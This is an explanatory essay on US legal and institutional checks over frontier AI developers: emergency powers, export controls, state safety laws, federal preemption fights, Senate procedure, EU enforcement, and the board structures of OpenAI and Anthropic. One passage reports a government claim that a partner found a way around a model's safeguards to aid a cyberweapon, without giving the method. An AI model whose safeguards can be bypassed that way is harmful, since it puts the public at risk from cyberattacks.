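A president can dismiss a watchdog without declaring an emergency, but declaring one activates additional powers that Congress has already written into law. The US Constitution has no general emergency clause, so presidents rely mostly on these statutes and occasionally claim inherent powers as commander in chief.

### Declaring an emergency and ending one

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets the procedure. It grew out of a Senate committee that set out to study how to end the one emergency it knew about, and discovered that four were in force, one of them over a postal strike. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives* reprints the main provisions, which work as follows:

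1. The president declares a national emergency, notifies Congress and publishes the declaration in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The Act doesn't define an emergency.
2. The president specifies which statutory powers the declaration will activate, as the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* explains. There are well over a hundred to choose from.
3. The emergency lapses after a year unless the president publishes a renewal notice in the 90 days before the anniversary. The president can renew it any number of times.
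4. Every six months, each chamber of Congress is supposed to meet to consider a vote on ending it.

Under the original National Emergencies Act, simple majorities in both chambers of Congress could end an emergency without the president's approval. Then in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a deportation case, the Supreme Court struck down the "legislative veto", by which Congress cancelled executive decisions without passing a law. The Court held that anything with the force of law must pass both chambers and go to the president for signature or veto. Above the Law (2019) recounts that Congress then amended the Act to require a joint resolution, which a president can veto.

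Congress now needs two-thirds of both houses to end an emergency that the president wants to keep. In February 2019 Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border to get money for a wall that Congress had refused to fund. *Trust the Process*, by Manne and Weinberger, reports that the House voted 245 to 182 to end it and the Senate agreed by 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution. With the same turnout, an override would have needed 40 more votes in the House and eight more in the Senate, and the emergency continued. If every senator votes, 34 of them can keep an emergency going for as long as the president wants it.

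The six-month reviews have mostly not happened. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) counted 16 resolutions to end an emergency up to February 2025. One became law, with President Biden's signature, and ended the Covid emergency in 2023.

### Which powers reach AI?

Some of the broadest powers over developers don't require an emergency. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can make companies accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's, and can demand information about their industry. A data centre might have to serve the Pentagon before its other customers. Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Act to make developers report on their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. Most of the Act expires unless Congress keeps renewing it, so legislators get regular chances to narrow it.

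The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the president block, regulate or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, but only after declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. This power plainly covers a developer's dealings with foreign customers and suppliers. It might also cover a foreign fund's stake in the developer, but it is a poor fit for a purely domestic dispute between the government and an American company. The act also exempts "informational materials", and a developer could claim that a model's answers qualify.

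Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets a president take over or close radio stations in a national emergency, and do the same to wire communication facilities during a war or the threat of one. Lawyers disagree about whether this covers the internet. Applying it to a data centre that trains models would require an even broader reading, although cutting the centre's network connections would stop it from serving customers.

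### What courts do about it

In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, and he gave the mills back. Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion became more influential than the majority's, because he offered a way to sort such cases by what Congress had done.

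Suppose a president orders a developer to stop training a model. If a statute authorises such orders, presidential power is at its greatest and the developer will probably lose. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the order falls in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the result may depend more on events than on legal theory. If the order goes against Congress's express or implied will, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb" and rests only on constitutional powers that Congress can't take away. Truman was in that position, because Congress had considered a seizure power in 1947 and decided against it. If Congress voted down the AI Kill Switch Act and a president then shut down a model with no other statute authorising it, the developer's lawyers would cite Congress's 1947 decision. Their argument would be weaker if the bill had only died in committee.

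Courts have more often sided with presidents. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein cites the Supreme Court's approval of Lincoln's blockade of Southern ports, of the treatment of Japanese Americans in the Second World War and of Trump's first-term travel ban. He counts *Youngstown* and the cases on detention after the attacks of 11 September 2001 as exceptions. Some of these exceptions came late. The Court first let prisoners at Guantánamo Bay take their cases to federal judges in 2004, more than two years after the first prisoners arrived. Congress then tried to close the courts to them, and the Court did not hold until 2008 that the Constitution itself entitled them to challenge their detention.

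The most recent exception concerns tariffs. In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and used IEEPA to tax imports from nearly every country. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (20 February 2026), six Supreme Court justices held that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. They reasoned that tariffs are taxes, that the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress, and that Congress had not used IEEPA's word, "regulate", to give the president that power in any other law. No president had used IEEPA to impose tariffs in its first half-century.

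The justices said expressly that they were not defining the rest of the president's power to regulate imports. So a president can't use IEEPA to tax imported AI chips, but might still be able to use it to ban them. The justices also did not decide whether a court can review the emergency declaration itself, which the government claimed no court can do. The ruling concerns only what a president may do once an emergency exists.

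Chief Justice Roberts also argued that courts should require clear authorisation from Congress before they read a statute, even an emergency statute, as granting a vast power. Only two other justices joined that part of his opinion. The three liberal justices in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough. The principle has some support, because a majority rejected a similar argument for reading a statute generously in a 2023 case on student debt, but *Learning Resources* strengthened it less than Roberts wanted.

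The ruling also left other tariff laws in place. According to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the government had collected more than $130 billion under the unlawful tariffs, and it imposed replacements under a different statute within hours of the ruling. That statute caps tariffs at 15% and 150 days. The Court therefore did constrain Trump, by moving him from a power with no limits to one with limits on rate and duration, but this took about a year.

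### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump's main order on frontier AI rests on his general authority as president and invokes no emergency. The version in the Federal Register requires the director of the National Security Agency to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of hacking ability. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Developers could also work with officials to choose those partners.

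The Washington Times (2026) reported that Trump had postponed signing an earlier draft, under which government screening of products before release would also have been voluntary. The signed version adds that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and keep the United States ahead in AI.

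Formally, then, a developer can refuse, but that promise covers only what that one section authorises. Another clause preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws.

The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company could be sure of complying only by disabling both models for everyone. It did so that night.

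Anthropic and the administration disagree about why the administration imposed export controls. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the administration's account, which came from David Sacks. He said that a partner both sides trusted had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, that Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that export controls were a reluctant last resort. Anthropic replied that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow trick, and that the trick exposed minor flaws that other companies' public models could also find.

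The letter relied on export-control law. Commerce can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export, and has often done so to keep chip-making equipment from China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the letter was lawful. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the company "releases" the technology. People who type questions into Fable never see its code or its weights (the numbers that make up the model), and Commerce wrote in 2016 that potential access isn't a release. Rozenshtein thinks the legal theory is plausible for the weights and perhaps for some dangerous answers,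 but much weaker as a basis for restricting all use of the model.

A legal technology company sued on 23 June, but no court settled the matter before the controls ended. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026) dates their end to 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands.

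There is no public evidence that the government has halted a release under the June order. It did take two models off the market after their release, but under a different law. The closest case to a halt is GPT-5.6, which OpenAI limited to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The framework wasn't finished until early August, and the administration has not published it.

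The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these events amount to licensing without a statute. The think tank, which is close to the Democrats, accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But it objects that a company that has seen the government switch off a competitor's product will treat the next request as an order. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk that year, which made the threat easier to believe.

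"Licensing" is a fair word for June and early July, when one developer needed a licence and another waited for permission. It is less clear whether a standing system exists. A real licensing law would have published standards and a way to appeal. Because the framework is secret, neither Congress nor outsiders can tell whether officials are refusing releases, approving them without scrutiny or favouring friends.

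### Would AI make emergencies permanent?

Rozenshtein's 2025 lecture describes five ways in which AI could strengthen the presidency, the first of which is emergency power. Since courts rarely stop a president in an emergency, he thinks these powers have stayed in check because emergencies ended. But he argues that AI gives attackers a lasting advantage over defenders, so the threat would never recede far enough for the powers to lapse. He imagines an AI attack on the power grid or the banks. Within hours the president invokes IEEPA, the Defense Production Act and inherent authority, and AI systems begin to monitor network traffic and screen payments. The crisis ends in 48 hours, but the monitoring continues.

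Legally declared emergencies have long been common. Rozenshtein counts more than 40 in force, including one from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979. Presidents of both parties have renewed an emergency over foreign cyberattacks that was declared in 2015. They have used it mainly to freeze foreign hackers' assets, and it has not grown into general surveillance of American networks. AI might extend the reach of a permanent emergency from foreigners' bank accounts to systems that every American uses, which is a narrower and more plausible claim than Rozenshtein's.

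His technical premise is also uncertain. An AI that can find a hole in a bank's software for an attacker can also find it for the bank, and the June order sets up a clearinghouse for this kind of work. Defenders may be slower, since hospitals and water companies take months to install a patch, but a threat that lasted a few years while they caught up would be different from a permanent one.

Four months after he described judicial deference as almost automatic, the Supreme Court ruled against the president on tariffs. But Congress guards its power to tax more closely than any other, and a challenge to secret network monitoring after a real attack would be much harder to win.

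His scenario leaves out what the government can do without declaring an emergency. In the Fable episode, it used export rules to take a leading AI model offline worldwide in one evening. It did this without declaring an emergency, so Congress had no emergency to end. When the statute behind those rules lapsed in 2001, George W. Bush kept them in force by declaring an emergency. Presidents renewed that emergency every year until 2018, when Congress passed a permanent statute that made the rules ordinary law with no renewal date.

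Congress would have been too slow in any case. Even if the letter had rested on a declared emergency and a member had introduced a resolution that same day to end it, the first vote would not have been due until 30 June, the day the controls ended, because the Act gives a committee 15 days and the full chamber three more. The other chamber would have had until 18 July, and then the president could have vetoed the resolution.

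### Ackerman's escalator

Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional scholar at Yale, proposed a different default in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written with terrorist attacks in mind. The president could act alone for a week or two. After that, the emergency would end unless a majority of Congress voted to continue it for about two months. The next extension would need 60%, the one after that 70%, and every later one 80%. Ackerman called these rising thresholds a "supermajoritarian escalator".

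Under the current Act, opponents of an emergency need 67 senators to overcome a veto. Under Ackerman's escalator, 21 could end it after about six months by voting no. The border emergency of 2019, which 41 senators supported, would have failed at the first vote. The danger is that a small minority could cut off the response to an ongoing attack or demand favours in return for its votes. Ackerman answers that a threat lasting years calls for ordinary legislation, which a majority can pass and later amend.

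Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, law professors at Chicago and Harvard, think such designs miss what restrains a president. *The Executive Unbound* (2011) argues that legislatures and courts can't keep up with a modern executive in a crisis, and that legal limits give way under enough pressure. In their view, presidents hold back because they need public support, want to win elections and have to persuade people that they are acting in good faith. There is good evidence that legislatures, courts and legal limits are weak in a crisis. Congress ignored the six-month reviews it had set itself. Supermajorities are easy to find when people are frightened. Three days after the attacks of 11 September, the Senate authorised military force by 98 to 0 and the House by 420 to 1. Fable came back after talks between the company and the government, with no ruling from a judge.

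Law still restrained both presidents where politics had not. Truman returned the steel mills because he lost in court, and Trump's replacement tariffs came with a cap and an end date because the justices had ruled out the alternative. Political restraint also protects some people better than others. The wartime removal of Japanese Americans, for example, was popular. And voters can't punish what they don't know about, so Posner and Vermeule's mechanism is weakest where the government acts through confidential letters and an unpublished framework.

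South Africa has come close to testing the escalator. Its constitution lets parliament extend a state of emergency once by a simple majority and requires 60% for each further extension. When Covid arrived in 2020, the government instead used an ordinary statute to declare a "state of disaster", which a minister extended month by month for two years without the 60% rule ever applying.

Officials could avoid an escalator for AI emergencies in the same way, since export controls and the Defense Production Act are both available without a declaration. The Center for American Progress proposes disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override for any government restriction on a model, whatever legal authority officials use. Those checks would apply to orders to developers even without a declared emergency. They would not cover the monitoring systems in Rozenshtein's scenario, which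 would need their own expiry dates.

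## How can legislators and states be kept from acting?

Legislatures would have to pass the laws that put expiry dates and court review on emergency powers over AI. Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, so only state legislatures have acted. Since 2025 the White House, much of the industry and some members of Congress have tried to stop the states with federal bills, lawsuits, grant money and campaign donations. Senate procedure and secrecy have also slowed Congress.

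### What the states require

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places the heaviest duties on large developers, those with revenue above $500 million a year. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, roughly those that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and they may not punish staff who warn of catastrophic risks. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

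New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers much the same companies but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident, and it sets fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois' SB 315 adds annual audits of developers from 2028.

Two other California bills concern those who certify or audit AI. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, which would have given developers of certified models a defence in lawsuits over harm. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan proposed in AB 1405 that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also take complaints about them.

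SB 53 and the RAISE Act give states information and the power to impose a fine that a company with billions in revenue could easily pay. Neither law lets a state hold back a model, but they are among the very few binding American rules written for frontier developers.

### Ceilings, floors and gaps

The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can preempt state law and decide how far to go. For example, it could leave California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents in force except where a company can't obey both that deadline and a federal rule. It could set a 30-day federal deadline as a floor, which lets states be stricter, or as a ceiling, which doesn't. It could also forbid state reporting rules without replacing them.

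That last option leaves a gap, and American banking shows the risk of such gaps. In 2004 the federal regulator of national banks exempted them from many state laws against predatory mortgages, though its own rules were weak. Lei Ding, Roberto Quercia and colleagues found in 2012 that some types of loan from the exempted banks later defaulted more often where state law had been strict. Congress narrowed the exemption in 2010, after the financial crash.

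A federal law that blocks state rules without replacing them can be harder to defend in court. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't order states not to legislate. A preemption law has to regulate private parties, if only by giving them a right to act free of state regulation, as Congress did for airline fares in 1978.

### From the moratorium to the executive order

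In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws, with no federal safety rules to replace them. Its sponsors put it in a budget bill because such bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, while opponents can require 60 votes for most others. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on 1 July. A later attempt to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

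Trump then acted without Congress. A president can't repeal a state law by decree, so Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, aimed to make state AI laws costly to keep. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes two of its tools. One is a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The other is a funding condition that denies states with "onerous" AI laws any federal broadband money not needed for building networks. The whole broadband programme is worth $42.5 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the condition. He had a legal argument, because Congress must state the conditions on its grants clearly, and the executive added this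 one years after Congress had created the programme.

Lawsuits can push a state to weaken a law before any judge rules. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's broad AI law of 2024. In May 2026, with the suits undecided, the state replaced the law with a weaker one based on giving people notice. The lawsuits may not be the only reason, since Governor Jared Polis had signed the original with open misgivings and legislators had already postponed it once.

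In a clearer case, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, proposed safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection for frontier developers, and a House committee approved his bill without dissent. On 12 February the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to this "unfixable bill", as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. The letter had no legal force, but the president leads the party that governs Utah, and the bill died in the Senate. Fiefia has since beaten a sitting state senator in a June primary, by 69.5% to 30.5%, and plans to bring the bill back.

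The Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 on 1 July to seek comment on a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would preempt a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. Two days earlier, *Slaughter* had confirmed that the president can dismiss the commission's members at will. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement would not bind a court, though it might give companies a legal argument.

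### Development and use

On 20 March 2026 the White House published its National AI Framework, a set of recommendations for a federal law. MBHB's *Constitutional Collision* (2026) explains that the framework would leave states fairly free to regulate how people use AI, for example through general laws on fraud or child protection, but give them much less room to regulate how companies develop it. The administration argues that development crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security. The framework also recommends against creating a new federal rule-making body for AI.

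MBHB, a law firm, rightly worries that the line between development and use is too thin to be reliable. Suppose a state forbids chatbots to encourage self-harm in children. That is a rule about use, but a developer might have to train the model differently to obey it. A court could treat the law as regulating either development or use, and until it rules, the legislators who passed the law won't know whether they had the power to. MBHB's own example is weak because it suggests that a model's weights change as people use it. In practice, a company trains a model on users' conversations later, if at all.

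The split would end states' authority over almost everything their frontier AI laws cover, because those laws govern how companies build, test and report on models.

### A federal standard, and how it could turn into a gap

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It would have barred states from regulating AI development for three years and, in exchange, required the largest developers to publish safety plans and admit outside auditors every six months. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could preempt all three state frontier laws. The ban and the federal duties would have expired together unless Congress renewed them.

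In July the two moved the safety provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Despite the word "new", the clause appears to reach laws already in force, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets.

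Along with its ban, the bill would create a check that is stronger on paper than any the three states have. It would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The commerce secretary could suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days provisionally or 90 days after a formal finding, with a hearing and court review. Federal officials could not restrict a model on those grounds in any other way, so they probably could not repeat June's export-control letter if they gave imminent catastrophe as the reason.

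*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would not require the very largest developers to hire an independent verifier until a year after an under secretary, appointed by the commerce secretary, licenses the first one able to take the work. If the under secretary licensed nobody, that requirement would never take effect. The summary of section 9 mentions no matching delay for the preemption of state law, so states could lose the power to require such verification before any federally licensed verifier existed. A separate annual compliance audit would still apply.

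State attorneys general could enforce the federal rules, but if the US attorney general sued a developer, that suit would block new state suits over the same violations while it was pending and pause any already filed. An administration friendly to the developer could therefore hold up the states by filing its own suit, then settle it for a small sum.

On 19 November Trahan published a new outline in which federal law would set a minimum standard instead of a maximum, so more protective state laws would survive. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. According to Saxena, Obernolte had hoped in September for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December.

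At the start of December 2026, no federal statute preempts the state frontier laws. The full text of Trahan's rewrite was still unpublished in late November, and bills that this Congress doesn't pass expire when it ends in early January. A federal floor would also start a dispute over what counts as "more protective". For example, lawyers could argue either way about a state law that required faster incident reports but imposed lower fines.

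### One objection in the Senate

A single senator's objection blocked a bill for mandatory AI safety reviews on 29 September 2026, but it ruled out only a faster way to pass the bill, so the sponsor can keep trying. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, confirmed two days later that the objection came from a Republican and reported that the sponsor, Virginia Democrat Mark Warner, had promised to continue.

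Under the shortcut, called unanimous consent, a senator asks the chamber to pass a bill at once, without debate or a recorded vote. If even one senator objects, the request fails and the bill stays where it was. To pass it the ordinary way, the majority leader has to bring it to the floor and, if opponents resist, find 60 votes to end debate, sometimes twice for the same bill. That can take a week or more of the Senate's time.

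Two other AI bills failed in the same way that month, both sponsored and blocked by Republicans. On 16 September Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked a bill by John Kennedy of Louisiana that would have required an emergency off switch in advanced models. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul wanted a committee to study the question first, and that Kennedy feared more delay. On 30 September Ted Cruz of Texas blocked a bill by Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee that would have let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

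Senators often make these requests expecting to lose, because an objection puts an opponent on record. The more serious obstacle is that the majority leader controls the floor and committee chairs decide which bills get a hearing. Cruz chairs the Commerce Committee, which handles much technology law, so he can delay a bill without objecting on the floor. Negotiations had also stalled, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that senators might not even introduce a joint bill before the election.

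The 60-vote rule also protects the states, since a preemption bill normally needs 60 votes too. Senate Democrats will hold 56 seats from January, so they will need at least four Republican votes to pass an AI safety law over determined opposition, and Trump could still veto it.

### Secrecy and money

Legislators can't regulate what they don't know about. Because the June order's test and access framework are secret, a state senator drafting an audit law can't tell whether federal officials already do the same tests, or how well. The FRONTIER Act would help somewhat by sending state attorneys general reports on developers. But it gives only federal officials an express right to see the unredacted audit material, and a state attorney general who thinks a developer has redacted too much would have to ask the under secretary to review the redactions.

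Money affects who is willing to sponsor a bill. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million to oppose what they consider excessive AI regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own committees for state races. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which favours stronger safety rules.

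Because American law lets companies spend without limit on independent campaigning, neither Congress nor a state can simply cap these sums. A legislator who has watched a colleague face millions of dollars in attack adverts may choose another subject, even though the donations don't take away anyone's vote. Nobody can count the bills that legislators decided not to write. This deterrent seems to have limits. In an exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice in November.

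### One rule or fifty?

The natural case for federal law is that a model trained in Texas and served from Virginia reaches users in every state. A single large state can also set terms for everyone else, and a Nevadan who dislikes California's rules can't vote there. National security strengthens the argument, because federal agencies hold classified evidence about foreign hackers and weapons that state officials won't see.

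The industry's main complaint is that laws impose conflicting duties. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who leads the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association, cited laws that require a service to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information it may collect to do so. Schruers argued that small companies suffer most from such conflicts and that some of them may leave a state. His group has estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but that estimate depends on the group's assumptions about how fast companies would adopt AI.

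These are good arguments for tidying up the many state laws on chatbots and online services. They are much weaker against the frontier laws, whose heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Those companies have compliance departments, and they can meet both the 15-day and the 72-hour deadline by reporting within 72 hours.

The strongest objection to preemption is that it would take power from the state legislatures that have acted and leave it with Congress, which hasn't. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, warning that technology companies would use such a clause to get state measures struck down in court. Keith reported that Fiefia, who signed the letter, said at a panel in Washington on 1 December that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Fiefia accepts that the federal government should deal with catastrophic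 risks that cross state lines, so he objects less to a federal law than to a ban on improving it. Alan Butler of EPIC wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and to displace state rules only where they directly conflict with federal ones.

A floor of that kind would mean less uniform rules, and companies would still have to follow fifty legislatures. But it would let a state respond if Congress set the standard too low or a president declined to enforce it. That seems worth the extra compliance work, because the technology changes so quickly and federal enforcement now depends so heavily on the president.

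### The European Commission

Neither Congress nor a president can preempt European law. Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model, and order a company to restrict the model's availability in the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, compared with the $1 million that California can seek for a single violation.

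But the Commission's reach depends on the European market. A model that a developer uses only internally is largely outside the law, and the Hugging Face break-in began with such a model, one that hadn't been released. Systems used solely for military or national security purposes are exempt, so the Act doesn't protect citizens from a government that uses AI against them. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A developer can also decide that releasing a product in Europe isn't worth the trouble and withhold it, as Meta did with one of its models in 2024.

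The US government can punish the people and countries behind European technology rules, though it can't repeal the Act. In December 2025 the State Department barred Thierry Breton from entering the United States. He is a former commissioner who had championed the EU's separate law on online platforms. The administration has also threatened trade retaliation over such laws, so a commissioner deciding whether to fine an American developer has to consider what that might cost European exporters. Confidentiality rules cover much of what the Commission learns, so a member of Congress can't count on it to reveal what an American company has kept secret.

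## Can a developer's own governance bind its leaders?

European regulators have little power over a model that a company hasn't released, but the company's own directors can ask about it at their next meeting and dismiss the chief executive if they dislike the answer. Shareholders usually elect those directors, and most shareholders want profit. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore each gave power over the board to a separate body that is supposed to put the public first. Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, instead let one founder dominate the shareholder vote.

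### OpenAI's board against its chief executive

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its founders soon argued over who would control it. In 2017 Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever urged Elon Musk not to insist on a structure in which he could "become a dictator" if he chose to, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI and Constitutions, from My Hoover Institution Colleague Andy Hall* (2026). Musk left the board in 2018. A year later OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money and left the nonprofit's board in charge of it. The board chose its own members without a vote by investors, and it could dismiss the chief executive by majority vote.

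On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). Many also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Within five days the board agreed to reinstate Altman, and three of the four directors who had voted against him gave up their seats.

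The directors could lawfully have held out, since nobody had changed a rule or won a lawsuit, but they would have been left governing an organization with almost no staff.

The episode is weaker evidence about safety than people often assume. A law firm hired by the new board concluded in 2024 that the old board had acted within its authority, and had done so because of a breakdown of trust rather than a worry about product safety. Two of the departed directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, concluded more broadly in The Economist that year that self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit.

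In a paper Gioino describes, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School say they think guardians of this kind can bring about the opposite of what they want. They call this "Ben & Jerry's risk". When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and seven American states sold nearly $1 billion of their pension funds' holdings in Unilever. Unilever's market value fell by at least $20 billion in the months after the announcement, though investors had other complaints, including an unpopular bid for a drugmaker's consumer business. Unilever then gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories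 it controls, which the directors had tried to prevent, and later spun off its ice cream business.

Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI, where Altman stayed and the directors and researchers most concerned about safety left. Fried complained that nobody could easily remove the Ben & Jerry's directors, but OpenAI's directors, who were formally just as secure, lasted less than a week because the staff and the main investor could take the company's value elsewhere.

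### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI announced a plan in December 2024 to restructure so that its nonprofit would no longer control the business. It gave up that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it operates. They had a say because a charity's assets must serve its stated purpose, and state attorneys general in the US enforce this on the public's behalf.

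The restructuring went ahead in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares. The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the change on conditions that included these:

- The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
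- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not the shareholders' returns.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, up to halting the release of a model.
- The committee's chair may observe the company's board meetings but may not be one of its directors.
- OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before it makes significant changes to its governance.

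These terms are stronger than anything OpenAI had promised voluntarily, and public officials can go to court to enforce them. Their weakness is the directors' limited independence. Gioino reports that nearly every foundation director also sits on the company's board, and Fried argues that Altman selected the current board himself. A director who has approved a launch for the company is unlikely to question it for the foundation. The rule about the committee's chair helps, but it guarantees only one outsider on the committee.

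Fried also expects the terms to come under pressure. If investors balk at the structure when OpenAI tries to go public, he wouldn't be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement. Both attorneys general are elected, so a successor might be more willing to agree. He is less troubled that OpenAI dropped "safely" from its mission statement, because the foundation keeps its duties and its veto regardless.

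Musk sued OpenAI's leaders in 2024, arguing that they had betrayed the charitable purpose he had given money for. Former directors testified that Altman had misled them, but on 18 May 2026 a federal jury ruled against Musk. The October 2025 conditions stayed in place, and the two attorneys general remain the outsiders best able to enforce them.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic designed its arrangement before any crisis. Its paper *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, with no claim on profits, that lets the trustees elect and remove some of the directors. The number of directors they could elect rose in stages to a majority. Under the original design, the trustees also choose their own successors.

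The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They would have to persuade the directors they elected, or replace them with people who would do it. Some board decisions need more than a simple majority, which weakens the trust's directors further.

Anthropic also allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change or end the trust without the trustees' consent. Fried thinks this is what makes the arrangement workable, because trustees who fear removal won't push investors too far. That may well prevent conflict with investors, but it also makes the trustees likely to back down over a model that is dangerous and very profitable, which is when the public would most need them.

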